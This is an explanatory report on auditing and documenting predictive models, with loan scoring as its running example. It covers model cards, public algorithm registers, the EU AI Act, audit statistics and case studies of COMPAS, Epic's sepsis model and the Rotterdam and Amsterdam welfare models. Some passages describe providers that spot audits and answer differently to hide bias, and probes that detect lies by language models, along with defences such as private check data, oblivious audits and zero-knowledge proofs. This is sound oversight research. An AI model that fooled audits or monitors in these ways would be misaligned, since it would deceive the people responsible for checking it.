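Even a perfect model card could not show how well TabPFN predicts the bank's loans, because Prior Labs has never seen them. The analyst who built the loan formula had the training data, the weights and the test results, and could describe them together. The maker of a general model can document the network, but only the bank can document the rest, including which past loans it supplied and how often the predictions were wrong.

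The bank would have to run tests to fill this gap. With TabFM, it could run AI.EVALUATE separately for younger and older applicants, or for each district, and save the results.

According to Prior Labs' documentation, the free licence for its downloadable models allows a company to try TabPFN-3.5 on its own data, but a trial that influences budgets or the choice of supplier counts as commercial use and needs a separate licence. The free licence therefore does not cover the test that a careful bank would most want to run before buying the model.

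The person who runs a prediction command does not have to document anything. Google Cloud's AI.PREDICT returns only predictions and does not create a named model that could have a model card. An analyst who spent three weeks on a regression might not mind spending another afternoon describing it, but that afternoon would be nearly all of the work for someone who got predictions in a minute.

The lender might need only half a page to record the date, the query, where it keeps a copy of the loans, the error rates for the groups it cares about, and who approved the use of the predictions. An auditor would find more answers in this record than in the maker's card, and keeping it would not make the predictions less accurate.

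### Public registers of algorithms

Governments have started to publish lists of the systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). The Netherlands opened a national register in 2022, and Britain made entries compulsory for all central government departments in 2024. The European Union had 34 registers, according to a count published in 2025.

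Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 entries from national registers and international collections covering 72 countries. They matched the differently named columns to 23 common fields. They also distinguished two kinds of gap: a register may never ask for a piece of information, or it may ask and get no answer. Most of what an affected person would need falls into the first kind:

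| Field | Registers and collections that ask for it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Name of the system | 16 |
| Responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage (planned, in use, retired) | 14 |
| Risks | 2 |
| Legal basis | 2 |
| External evaluation | 2 |
| How to appeal | 1 |

Only the American inventory has a field for appeals, and agencies often leave it blank. On average, 55% of its 21 fields are filled in, the lowest rate in the comparison. Argentina's register is 100% complete but has only five fields. A typical American entry has 11 or 12 fields filled in, more than twice as many as an Argentine one, so ranking registers by completion rate would favor the one with the fewest fields.

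A system may exist even if a person can't find an entry for it. The Dutch register has 1,507 entries, and a European collection called Public Sector Tech Watch has 168 for the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could confirm only nine matches between the two. They may have missed some because the names differed, and a citizen searching for the system that handled her case might miss it for the same reason.

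Completed register entries can also be unhelpful. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) asked ombudsmen and civil society organisations to use a municipality's entry for a system called Avola. The entry "raised more questions than it answered", and the study found the information too abstract to mean much to outsiders. The participants' job is to scrutinise public bodies, so an ordinary resident would probably have learned even less. The study recommends involving such experts in the design of registers, on which governments have mostly consulted the general public.

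### Cheap disclosure or box-ticking

The main argument for documentation is that it takes little effort to produce and use. A card takes hours to write, needs no access to the weights and can serve thousands of readers. It can also be available before anyone has been harmed, whereas an investigation usually starts afterwards. Public scoring seems to encourage disclosure. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The fall a year later suggests that the effect may not last, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to increase disclosure on many of the topics where companies are most secretive.

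Sceptics reply that people get credit just for filling in a form, as with the complete required fields on Hugging Face and the full marks for Argentina. Documentation also takes staff time that public bodies may not have, according to the study of the Avola entry. If the result is too vague to use, that time might have been spent testing the system.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) examines model cards that a language model drafts from material such as the documented model's research paper and configuration files. This could fill many empty sections with little effort. But if nobody has measured how often a loan model is wrong about young applicants, the language model has no error rate to report. It may leave the section empty, which shows readers that information is missing, or fill it with plausible general remarks, which would raise the card's completeness score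 and make the missing test harder to notice.

Documentation is most useful for facts that only the maker knows and that others could later check, such as the version, data sources, licence and exact test results. General assurances about fairness or responsible use are much less useful. Even openly leaving something out can help an auditor. If a model card gives no error rates by group, for example, she knows to test those first.

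### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires detailed documentation for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 11, the provider must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's purpose and versions, the main design choices, the origin and cleaning of the training data, arrangements for human oversight, test results, accuracy for specific groups of people, and a plan for monitoring the system in use.

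This goes well beyond a model card, but its readers are regulators. The public gets a shorter entry in an EU database of high-risk systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* notes that even these entries are not public for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where the people affected may have the most at stake.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applied the high-risk duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like this to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender has to check which date is in force. Separate documentation duties for makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's guidelines mainly limit that category to large models that can generate language, images or video, which probably excludes a network that only fills in a column of a table.

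If so, a lender that builds a credit-scoring system on TabFM would have to document a network it did not make. For such cases, the Act requires a written agreement under which the component's supplier provides the necessary information. Google Cloud's public page on AI.PREDICT would not be enough, so the lender would have to ask Google for the model's version and the sampling method before it could complete its documentation.

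## Simulated audits: what each kind of access reveals

Documents give an auditor the lender's own account of its model, but she has to test the model to check whether it approves two groups of applicants equally often. What she can establish depends on how many applications she is allowed to submit and how much she can see besides the decisions.

### Measuring a gap in approval rates

Suppose the auditor submits 200 realistic applications from people born in the country and 200 from people born abroad. The model approves 104 of the first group (52%) and 88 of the second (44%), a gap of 8 percentage points. Another 400 applications would give a somewhat different gap, so she calculates a 95% margin of error:

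1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applications. With both rates near one half, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.098, or about 10 points. The true gap could plausibly be from −2 to 18 points, so the audit cannot rule out that the model approves both groups equally often.

Halving the margin takes four times as many applications. A margin of 2 points needs about 4,800 per group, or 9,600 in all. The margin is also wider when one group is small. If 360 of the original 400 applications came from one group and 40 from the other, the margin would be 16 points instead of 10. A fast model can answer 9,600 queries quickly, but the auditor has to find or construct that many realistic applications.

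An auditor needs far fewer queries when using pairs of invented applicants who differ only in place of birth. If the model decided differently in 12 of 200 pairs, and 10 of those decisions went against the foreign-born applicant, the gap would be 4 percentage points with a margin of about 3.3. The margin is smaller because everything else, including income, is the same within each pair. But this test measures only the effect of changing place of birth alone. The loan formula has no term for place of birth, so it would show no gap in this test, even if it refused more foreign-born applicants because their incomes were lower. The auditor has to know which of the two gaps the law covers.

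The auditor also has to know who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 5 points, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the presumption. With 200 applications per group, if the lender is presumed to comply, the auditor can report a violation only when the measured gap exceeds about 13 points. If the lender is presumed not to comply, even a measured gap of zero would not clear it. With 4,800 per group, the auditor could report a violation above 6.7 points and clear the lender below 3.3, so the presumption would affect the result only between those values.

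The presumption also affects how much the lender will want to help. A lender gains from supplying more data only if it is presumed not to comply, because it then needs the data to clear itself. Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules on hiring software require audits to be "statistically significant" without specifying the presumption. They also warn about running many tests at once. If an auditor made 20 independent comparisons between groups that the model treated equally, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

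### Whether queries are enough

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because only a test of the finished model shows what it does. Queries are also practical for a regulator with many lenders to check, because she can send the same applications to all of them and try situations that have not yet come up, without collecting their code or customer records.

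Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone leave too much unexamined. A form with only 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible sets of answers, so an auditor mostly finds the failures she thinks to look for. She also can't separate the model from the software around it. If the lender's system refuses every incomplete form before the model receives it, she sees only a refusal. When she does find a fault, the builder can learn little from the outputs about what to repair.

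An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output, and use the results to find applications that the model handles badly, usually much more quickly than by trying inputs at random. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities or tendencies that its ordinary answers do not show. Training data and records of the company's own tests help her decide where to look and trace a fault to its source.

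Casper and colleagues add that internal access can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which a finite number of queries cannot provide without further assumptions. In their example, a chatbot probably does not adapt its answers to a user's politics if nobody can tell from its internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal. An auditor could search a loan model's internal values for place of birth in the same way. A failed search is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because it can miss information that the model uses. In the TabPFN experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a probe could not recover the weights behind the outcomes from the pooled activations, although accurate predictions depended on those weights.

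Casper and colleagues mostly discuss language models with rare or hidden failures, while Cen and Alur's main example is the New York law, which concerns the rates at which software selects people from different groups. Cen and Alur doubt that measuring those rates requires more than queries, but they accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer worked carefully. Neither paper supports Google's claim, made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better methods, such as input/output auditing, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

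### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and colleagues studied what audits need by measuring how much each kind of resource helps. They trained a neural network, called a probe, to audit another model. They then varied how much of the model's internal calculation the probe could access, how many queries it received, and how many weights it had, which represented the auditor's computing power.

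Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five inputs. Each classifier had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, with 865 weights in all, and returned yes or no. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only this answer. The second level added the log-odds, and the remaining levels added the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. BigQuery's AI.PREDICT returns probabilities along with labels, so its users have roughly the second level of access.

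In the first task, the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions from a classifier. One of the five inputs gave the person's group. The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers on artificial data, rewarding or penalising unequal treatment to different degrees so the gaps varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses, half from each group. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and tested it on 253 others.

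In another task, the probe had to detect altered answers. It received a query and a response, and judged whether the response was the classifier's real answer to that query. For the last task, the researchers used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights, and the probe judged whether a reply was a lie. The table shows what each resource contributed:

| Task | More data | Larger probe | More internal access |
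|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting altered answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detecting lies | AUC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | AUC rises by 0.035 at most, given 3,000 replies | AUC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer |

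Access to the hidden layers improved the estimate of the gap by only 1 to 3 percentage points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average answers, and auditors can see the answers from outside. More queries improved the estimate by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 weights. If the legal limit is 5 points, an improvement of that size could easily change the verdict.

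A larger probe helps partly because of how the experiment was designed. The researchers gave the probe the distance between every pair of queries, so with 100 queries its input was 5,450 numbers. A budget of 10,000 weights left each layer only two units wide. An auditor who only counts approvals needs no probe and hardly any computing power.

By contrast, the probe did no better than chance at detecting altered answers when it received only yes or no, because a bare refusal looks the same whether or not it is the model's real answer. The AUC in the table, which is the probability that the probe rates an altered answer as more suspicious than a genuine one, stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or weights the probe had.

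On average, the log-odds raised the AUC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input helps because it keeps details that later layers lose. Even with every layer visible, the average AUC was only about 0.69, so the probe would rank about three in ten pairs incorrectly.

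A lie-detecting probe that saw one hidden layer and learned from 100 replies did slightly better than one that saw no hidden layers and learned from 3,000 (AUC 0.92 against 0.90). But even with full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the training examples. For one kind, the AUC was close to chance on two of the models, and more access lowered it. The probe had probably learned features of one kind of lie rather than of lying in general. An auditor who trains a detector on one kind of altered loan decision might likewise find that it works poorly on another.

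Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use such results to bargain. A lender that refuses to open its model could offer several thousand more queries instead, which may be a good exchange if the audit concerns approval rates. When the audit concerned altered answers and the probe saw only the label, more queries could not make up for the lack of access.

### What small classifiers can show

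The experiment shows that more internal access does not always improve an audit much, and that its value depends on the question. A model with a few hundred weights is enough to show this, because one clear counterexample refutes the general claim that auditors should always ask for internal access first. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to hold for a bank's model. Real loan applications have more than five inputs, many of them related in ways that the artificial data lacked. A prediction from TabFM also depends on a table of past loans, and the experiment included nothing comparable.

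The probe learned to estimate gaps from more than a thousand similar classifiers whose true gaps were known, whereas a real auditor usually has one model and no known gaps to learn from. The gap figures also come from charts that show the best of 64 runs at each setting, chosen by test score, which overstates the probe's performance. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

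Internal access in this experiment meant seeing activations for a fixed number of queries. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on her own computer as often as she likes and check the answers the lender reports against her own copy. The researchers did not test this kind of access, or access to training data and documents, so their results on the approval gap do not refute Casper and colleagues' case for white-box and outside-the-box access.

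### Checking that the answers are genuine

Cen and Alur say that black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, although they also list manipulation as a problem for future work. Their claim is too strong, because a provider that recognises an audit may answer it differently from ordinary requests.

An auditor can check a provider's answers against data the provider does not control. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose that she collect her own cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay. She then sets a limit on how often a competent model should be wrong about these cases, and treats the provider's answers as suspect if they are wrong more often than that.

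For this check, the auditor has to collect the cases and keep them private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check offers no protection if the provider knows what she will compare the answers with. A public benchmark is therefore unsuitable, even if its data are good.

Private data does not always solve the problem either. In simulations with American employment records and photographs of celebrities, providers could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the auditor had up to 5,000 cases, the difference a provider could conceal shrank to zero on an easy task, recognising whether a person is smiling. Some of it remained in the other three settings, because even an honest provider's model makes many mistakes on harder tasks and the auditor has to tolerate them. A lending audit would probably have the same problem, because loan defaults are hard to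 predict.

Another defence hides which queries count. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a procedure that would work like this for the lender:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large set of applications, for example 13,500.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest does not reveal the answers, but it lets her detect any later change.
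3. The auditor picks a random part of the set, for example 6,750 applications, and sends encrypted requests for those answers. The lender's computer processes the requests without learning which answers she wants.
4. She calculates the approval gap from the answers. She also includes some check queries, for which she already has a reliable answer from another source.

The encryption guarantees that the lender cannot tailor its answers to the applications that count. The check queries are a separate safeguard, and they detect false answers only with some probability. If a share *s* of the answers is false and the lender fails to recognise a check query with probability *q*, then *k* check queries catch at least one false answer with probability 1 − (1 − *qs*)*ᵏ*. For *s* = 1%, *q* = 0.8 and *k* = 50, this is 33%.

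Godinot and colleagues calculated this probability for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. On data about credit card defaults, with 50 check queries, hiding the audit raised the chance of catching false answers about one sex from 20% to 36%. For race in the COMPAS data on reoffending, the chance rose from 68% to 90%. With five check queries, the figures for credit cards were only 2% and 4%. Detection is especially weak for small groups. On a dataset of social media posts where the smaller language group made up 8%, even 50 check queries gave a probability below 3%.

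These percentages come from formulas, and the improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. The calculation assumes that a provider who cannot see the audit removes its whole gap to be as sure as possible of passing, whereas in an ordinary audit it hides only half. A provider that accepted a substantial risk of failing would be about as hard to catch as before, but the auditor would still gain because the provider could no longer be confident of passing.

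All 6,750 encrypted requests should take seconds once the system is set up, since one request took about a millisecond in the smallest test, which used a database far larger than 13,500 yes-or-no answers. The lender has to run its model on twice as many applications as the auditor will use, but the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. If the agreed set does not resemble the lender's real applicants, the auditor can still learn little from a good result about how the model treats them.

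### Proofs about a secret model

A lender can also prove facts about its model without revealing the model itself. It first publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the lender cannot later find different weights that match it. When the auditor sends test applications, the lender returns the approval gap with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that the committed model has that gap on those applications. The auditor can check the proof without learning anything else about the model.

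The lender could later attach a similar proof to each decision. The refused applicant would then know that the decision came from the model the auditor had approved, but neither she nor the auditor would know why the model produced it.

Proofs can cover training as well. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes *ZkAudit*, a system in which the provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about either and receive answers with proofs. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers a proof of training for XGBoost. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that the builder trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint. An auditor of the loan model could use a proof of training to confirm which past loans produced the weights, instead of relying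 on the lender's documents.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate with a valid proof for a known set of cases may not hold for new ones, such as future customers. The test data must therefore be independent of both the model and its training data.

The main drawback of these proofs is the computation they require. *FairZK* (2025) reports proving the fairness of a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. It saves time by using the weights and summary information about the inputs instead of running the model on a set of cases. For language models with tens of billions of weights, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the computation needed for proofs as still prohibitive. TabFM, with about 409 million weights, is between the two in size. However, proof time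 depends heavily on the type of network, and a proof of one TabFM prediction would also have to cover the table of past loans.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. The provider runs the test inside a protected part of a processor, which issues a signed statement of which model ran and under what conditions. The auditor then has to trust the processor's manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits on request, proofs of only a sample for a continuous stream of decisions, and secure hardware where people are willing to trust the manufacturer.

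All these methods need the provider's cooperation, and a bank that uses TabFM through BigQuery could not commit to weights that only Google holds. But it could commit to its own table of past loans every day at almost no cost. If a customer disputed a refusal a year later, the bank could then show that it had not changed the table since.

### Objections about secrecy and privacy

Companies object that auditors could expose trade secrets or personal data. Even black-box access carries this risk. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used queries alone to learn about a model's design and extract some of its training data. The law often partly supports the companies' objection. Cen and Alur quote California's consumer privacy act, which does not require companies to divulge trade secrets in the risk assessments it mandates, and note that European data protection law limits audits to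 what is necessary and proportionate.

Casper and colleagues reply that companies can allow deep inspection without handing over a copy of the model. An auditor could send her analysis to the company's servers and receive only the results. She could develop it beforehand on a mock model with invented data, so she would need less time with the real one. For more flexible work, she could go to a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, which are standard in financial auditing, would limit how she could use the information afterwards.

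These measures reduce the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues argue that the remaining risk may be no greater than what companies already accept from their own staff, since AI developers regularly hire researchers from one another. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to give auditors remote access that is both flexible and secure. Some harmless-looking combinations of internal values could let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

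An auditor could study the downloadable version of TabFM without invading anyone's privacy, because the network was trained only on artificial tables. But to reproduce a single loan refusal, she would also need the rows that BigQuery drew from the lender's table of past loans, which could include the financial records of thousands of other customers.

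## Investigations of models in use

People who investigate a model already in use have to work with what a records request turns up, a hospital stores or a city agrees to share, whereas researchers who simulate an audit decide how much of the model the auditor can see. Investigations of four models that have affected people's freedom, medical care or income show how much this access matters.

### COMPAS: scores and outcomes without the formula

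COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported for the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS was biased against black people, in *Machine Bias*. They did not have the formula. ProPublica says Northpointe, which made COMPAS, explained the basics the day before publication but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

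The reporters therefore compared scores with outcomes. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched names and birth dates to public criminal records, which gave them two years of follow-up for 7,214 defendants. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk:

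| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been scored as higher risk. According to ProPublica's summary, Northpointe defended the test by saying that it classified black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. The last row of the table supports this.

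Both sides can be right because the figures depend on one another. Let *p* be the share of a group that police arrest again, *v* the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and *m* the share of repeat offenders whom the score rates as low risk. The share of other defendants with a higher-risk rating is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people flagged as high risk are re-arrested (*v*), and 35% of the people who are re-arrested were not flagged (*m*). The formula then gives a false positive rate of 45% for a group with a re-arrest rate of 51%, but only 28% for a group with a re-arrest rate of 39%. As long as the re-arrest rates differ, no imperfect score can make all three kinds of error equal across the groups. People can use outcome data to measure how the errors fall on each group, but they still have to decide which inequality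 matters most.

To test whether race itself affected COMPAS scores, ProPublica also fitted a regression to them. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later behaviour. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that this does not show that COMPAS uses race, because the regression models age badly.

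Rudin and colleagues investigated how COMPAS treats age, starting from Northpointe's documentation, which describes the score as a weighted sum. Only age and age at first arrest can lower it. The lowest scores at each age should therefore belong to people with no earlier crimes, and the lower edge of a chart of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. This edge was a curve, not the straight line the documentation implies. The raw score fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve and tried to predict what was left, knowing a defendant's race hardly helped.

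Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the published version sorts people into three age bands. Their objection still applies, because a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall in the same band. If black defendants are younger on average within a band, an effect of age can appear as an effect of race. But their own reconstruction is also a conjecture, made without any of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. Only Northpointe could check their result, although anyone with the formula could have settled the question about age in minutes.

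ProPublica published its data, which let others find its mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports an error in how ProPublica built the two-year dataset, which inflated the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The first and last rows of the table are therefore unreliable, but correcting the error barely changes the two rows in between.

The secrecy also harmed individuals. A parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez after a mistake on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could identify the wrong entry but could not show that it had affected his score. The loan applicant, who had the formula, could check the effect of such a mistake with a pocket calculator.

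COMPAS remained in use. Severson's draft report, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), covers four years of COMPAS predictions at one American jail.

### Epic's sepsis model: a hospital tests its own supplier

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It was a logistic regression, the same type of model as the loan formula, with a penalty on large weights. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

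A hospital that runs Epic's sepsis model can test it without Epic's cooperation, because the hospital already has the scores and the patients' records. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the two for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. At the alert threshold the Michigan researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

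Epic replied that the researchers had set the alert level too low for doctors and nurses, and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher alert level would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on that level.

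Part of the gap came from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called the codes imprecise, though he accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under that definition. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

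A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital found a more serious problem, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its researchers repeated the comparison with progressively earlier predictions:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
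| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection. Before they ordered one, the model did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that it relied on signs that doctors were already concerned, such as tests and antibiotics. This resembles the leakage that AutoML users looked for by hand, and it makes a warning useless because the doctor already knows of the risk. A doctor who saw antibiotics in the list of inputs might have suspected the problem, but measuring its effect required the times in the patient records.

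Epic replaced the regression with boosted trees in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had begun in February 2021, months before the critical study appeared, so the study cannot have been the original reason for the change.

The new version of the sepsis model is harder to interpret but more accurate than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. Measured against the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90. After adjusting for how common sepsis was in each group, the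 study found no clear sign that the new version worked worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because the patients had no blood count in their first hour and Epic advises against relying on the scores without one.

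Hospitals train the new version on their own patients, so a test at one hospital is limited evidence of how well it works at another. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, a health system in Atlanta. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran their hospitals' version silently for almost six months before deciding whether to use it. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. For the definition used in training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test, another early sign that doctors suspect sepsis. The old problem may therefore partly remain.

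Hospitals were slow to switch to the new version. Wong and colleagues report that 95 health care organisations were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Rotterdam: the model itself

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It selected about 1,000 people a year, and investigators searched the homes of some of them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model. The city supplied the source code, a list of the 315 inputs, internal evaluations and finally the model file, which contained 500 boosted trees. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data, but it sent a web page of charts whose code accidentally contained the real rows of that data, without names.

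With the file, the reporters could score anyone. They made two copies of the training data, one in which everybody spoke poor Dutch and one in which everybody spoke it well, and left the other facts unchanged. People were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score in the copy with poor Dutch. In the same test with gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get one. When the reporters changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people may be unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child, so the model's scores for them could be arbitrary.

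Another fault was in the training data, where only 52 people, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Yet age was by far the most influential input, and the model had learned from these few examples to give young people higher scores.

The code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the staff handbook did not mention the script and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. An internal evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, often unintentionally, so a 50% improvement would mean roughly 32 cases per 100 investigations instead of 21.

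The reporters could show that the model scored women higher, but not whether it was wrong about women more often, because they did not know which people in the data had broken the rules. ProPublica had the opposite problem with COMPAS, because it knew the outcomes but could not run the model.

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, more than a year before the investigation came out. The city also concluded that language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

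### Amsterdam: a readable model that was still unfair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, flagged new welfare applications that might contain errors for staff to review more closely. It was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, few enough for an auditor to study every curve. The inputs did not include gender or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents and code in January 2023, and the city complied immediately.

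Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests for the city to run. The city returned counts of right and wrong decisions for eight demographic characteristics. This arrangement resembles the remote access that Casper and colleagues propose, but it required the reporters to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

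The counts for the first version show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch citizenship by the first three measures and to Dutch citizens by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared even worse on that measure and were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality.

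To correct this, the city changed the weight of past cases in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. When the city tested the retrained model on earlier applications, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between Dutch citizens and others, shown in the last row of the table, grew. Full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse.

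The city then used the retrained model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of this may be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The model also led to more investigations than the manual process, although the city had wanted fewer, and those investigations were hardly any more likely to find a problem. In November 2023 the city announced that it would drop the model.

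One likely reason for the extra investigations is that caseworkers had judged more than half of the training cases to deserve investigation, while the manual process flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city could have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Nobody could have foreseen the reversal by reading the 15 curves, because how often the model wrongly flags women also depends on which women apply and on what investigators find when they check. The city admitted that its caseworkers' judgements, which served as the correct answers in training, were open to interpretation, and a readable model can reproduce a caseworker's prejudice just as an opaque one can.

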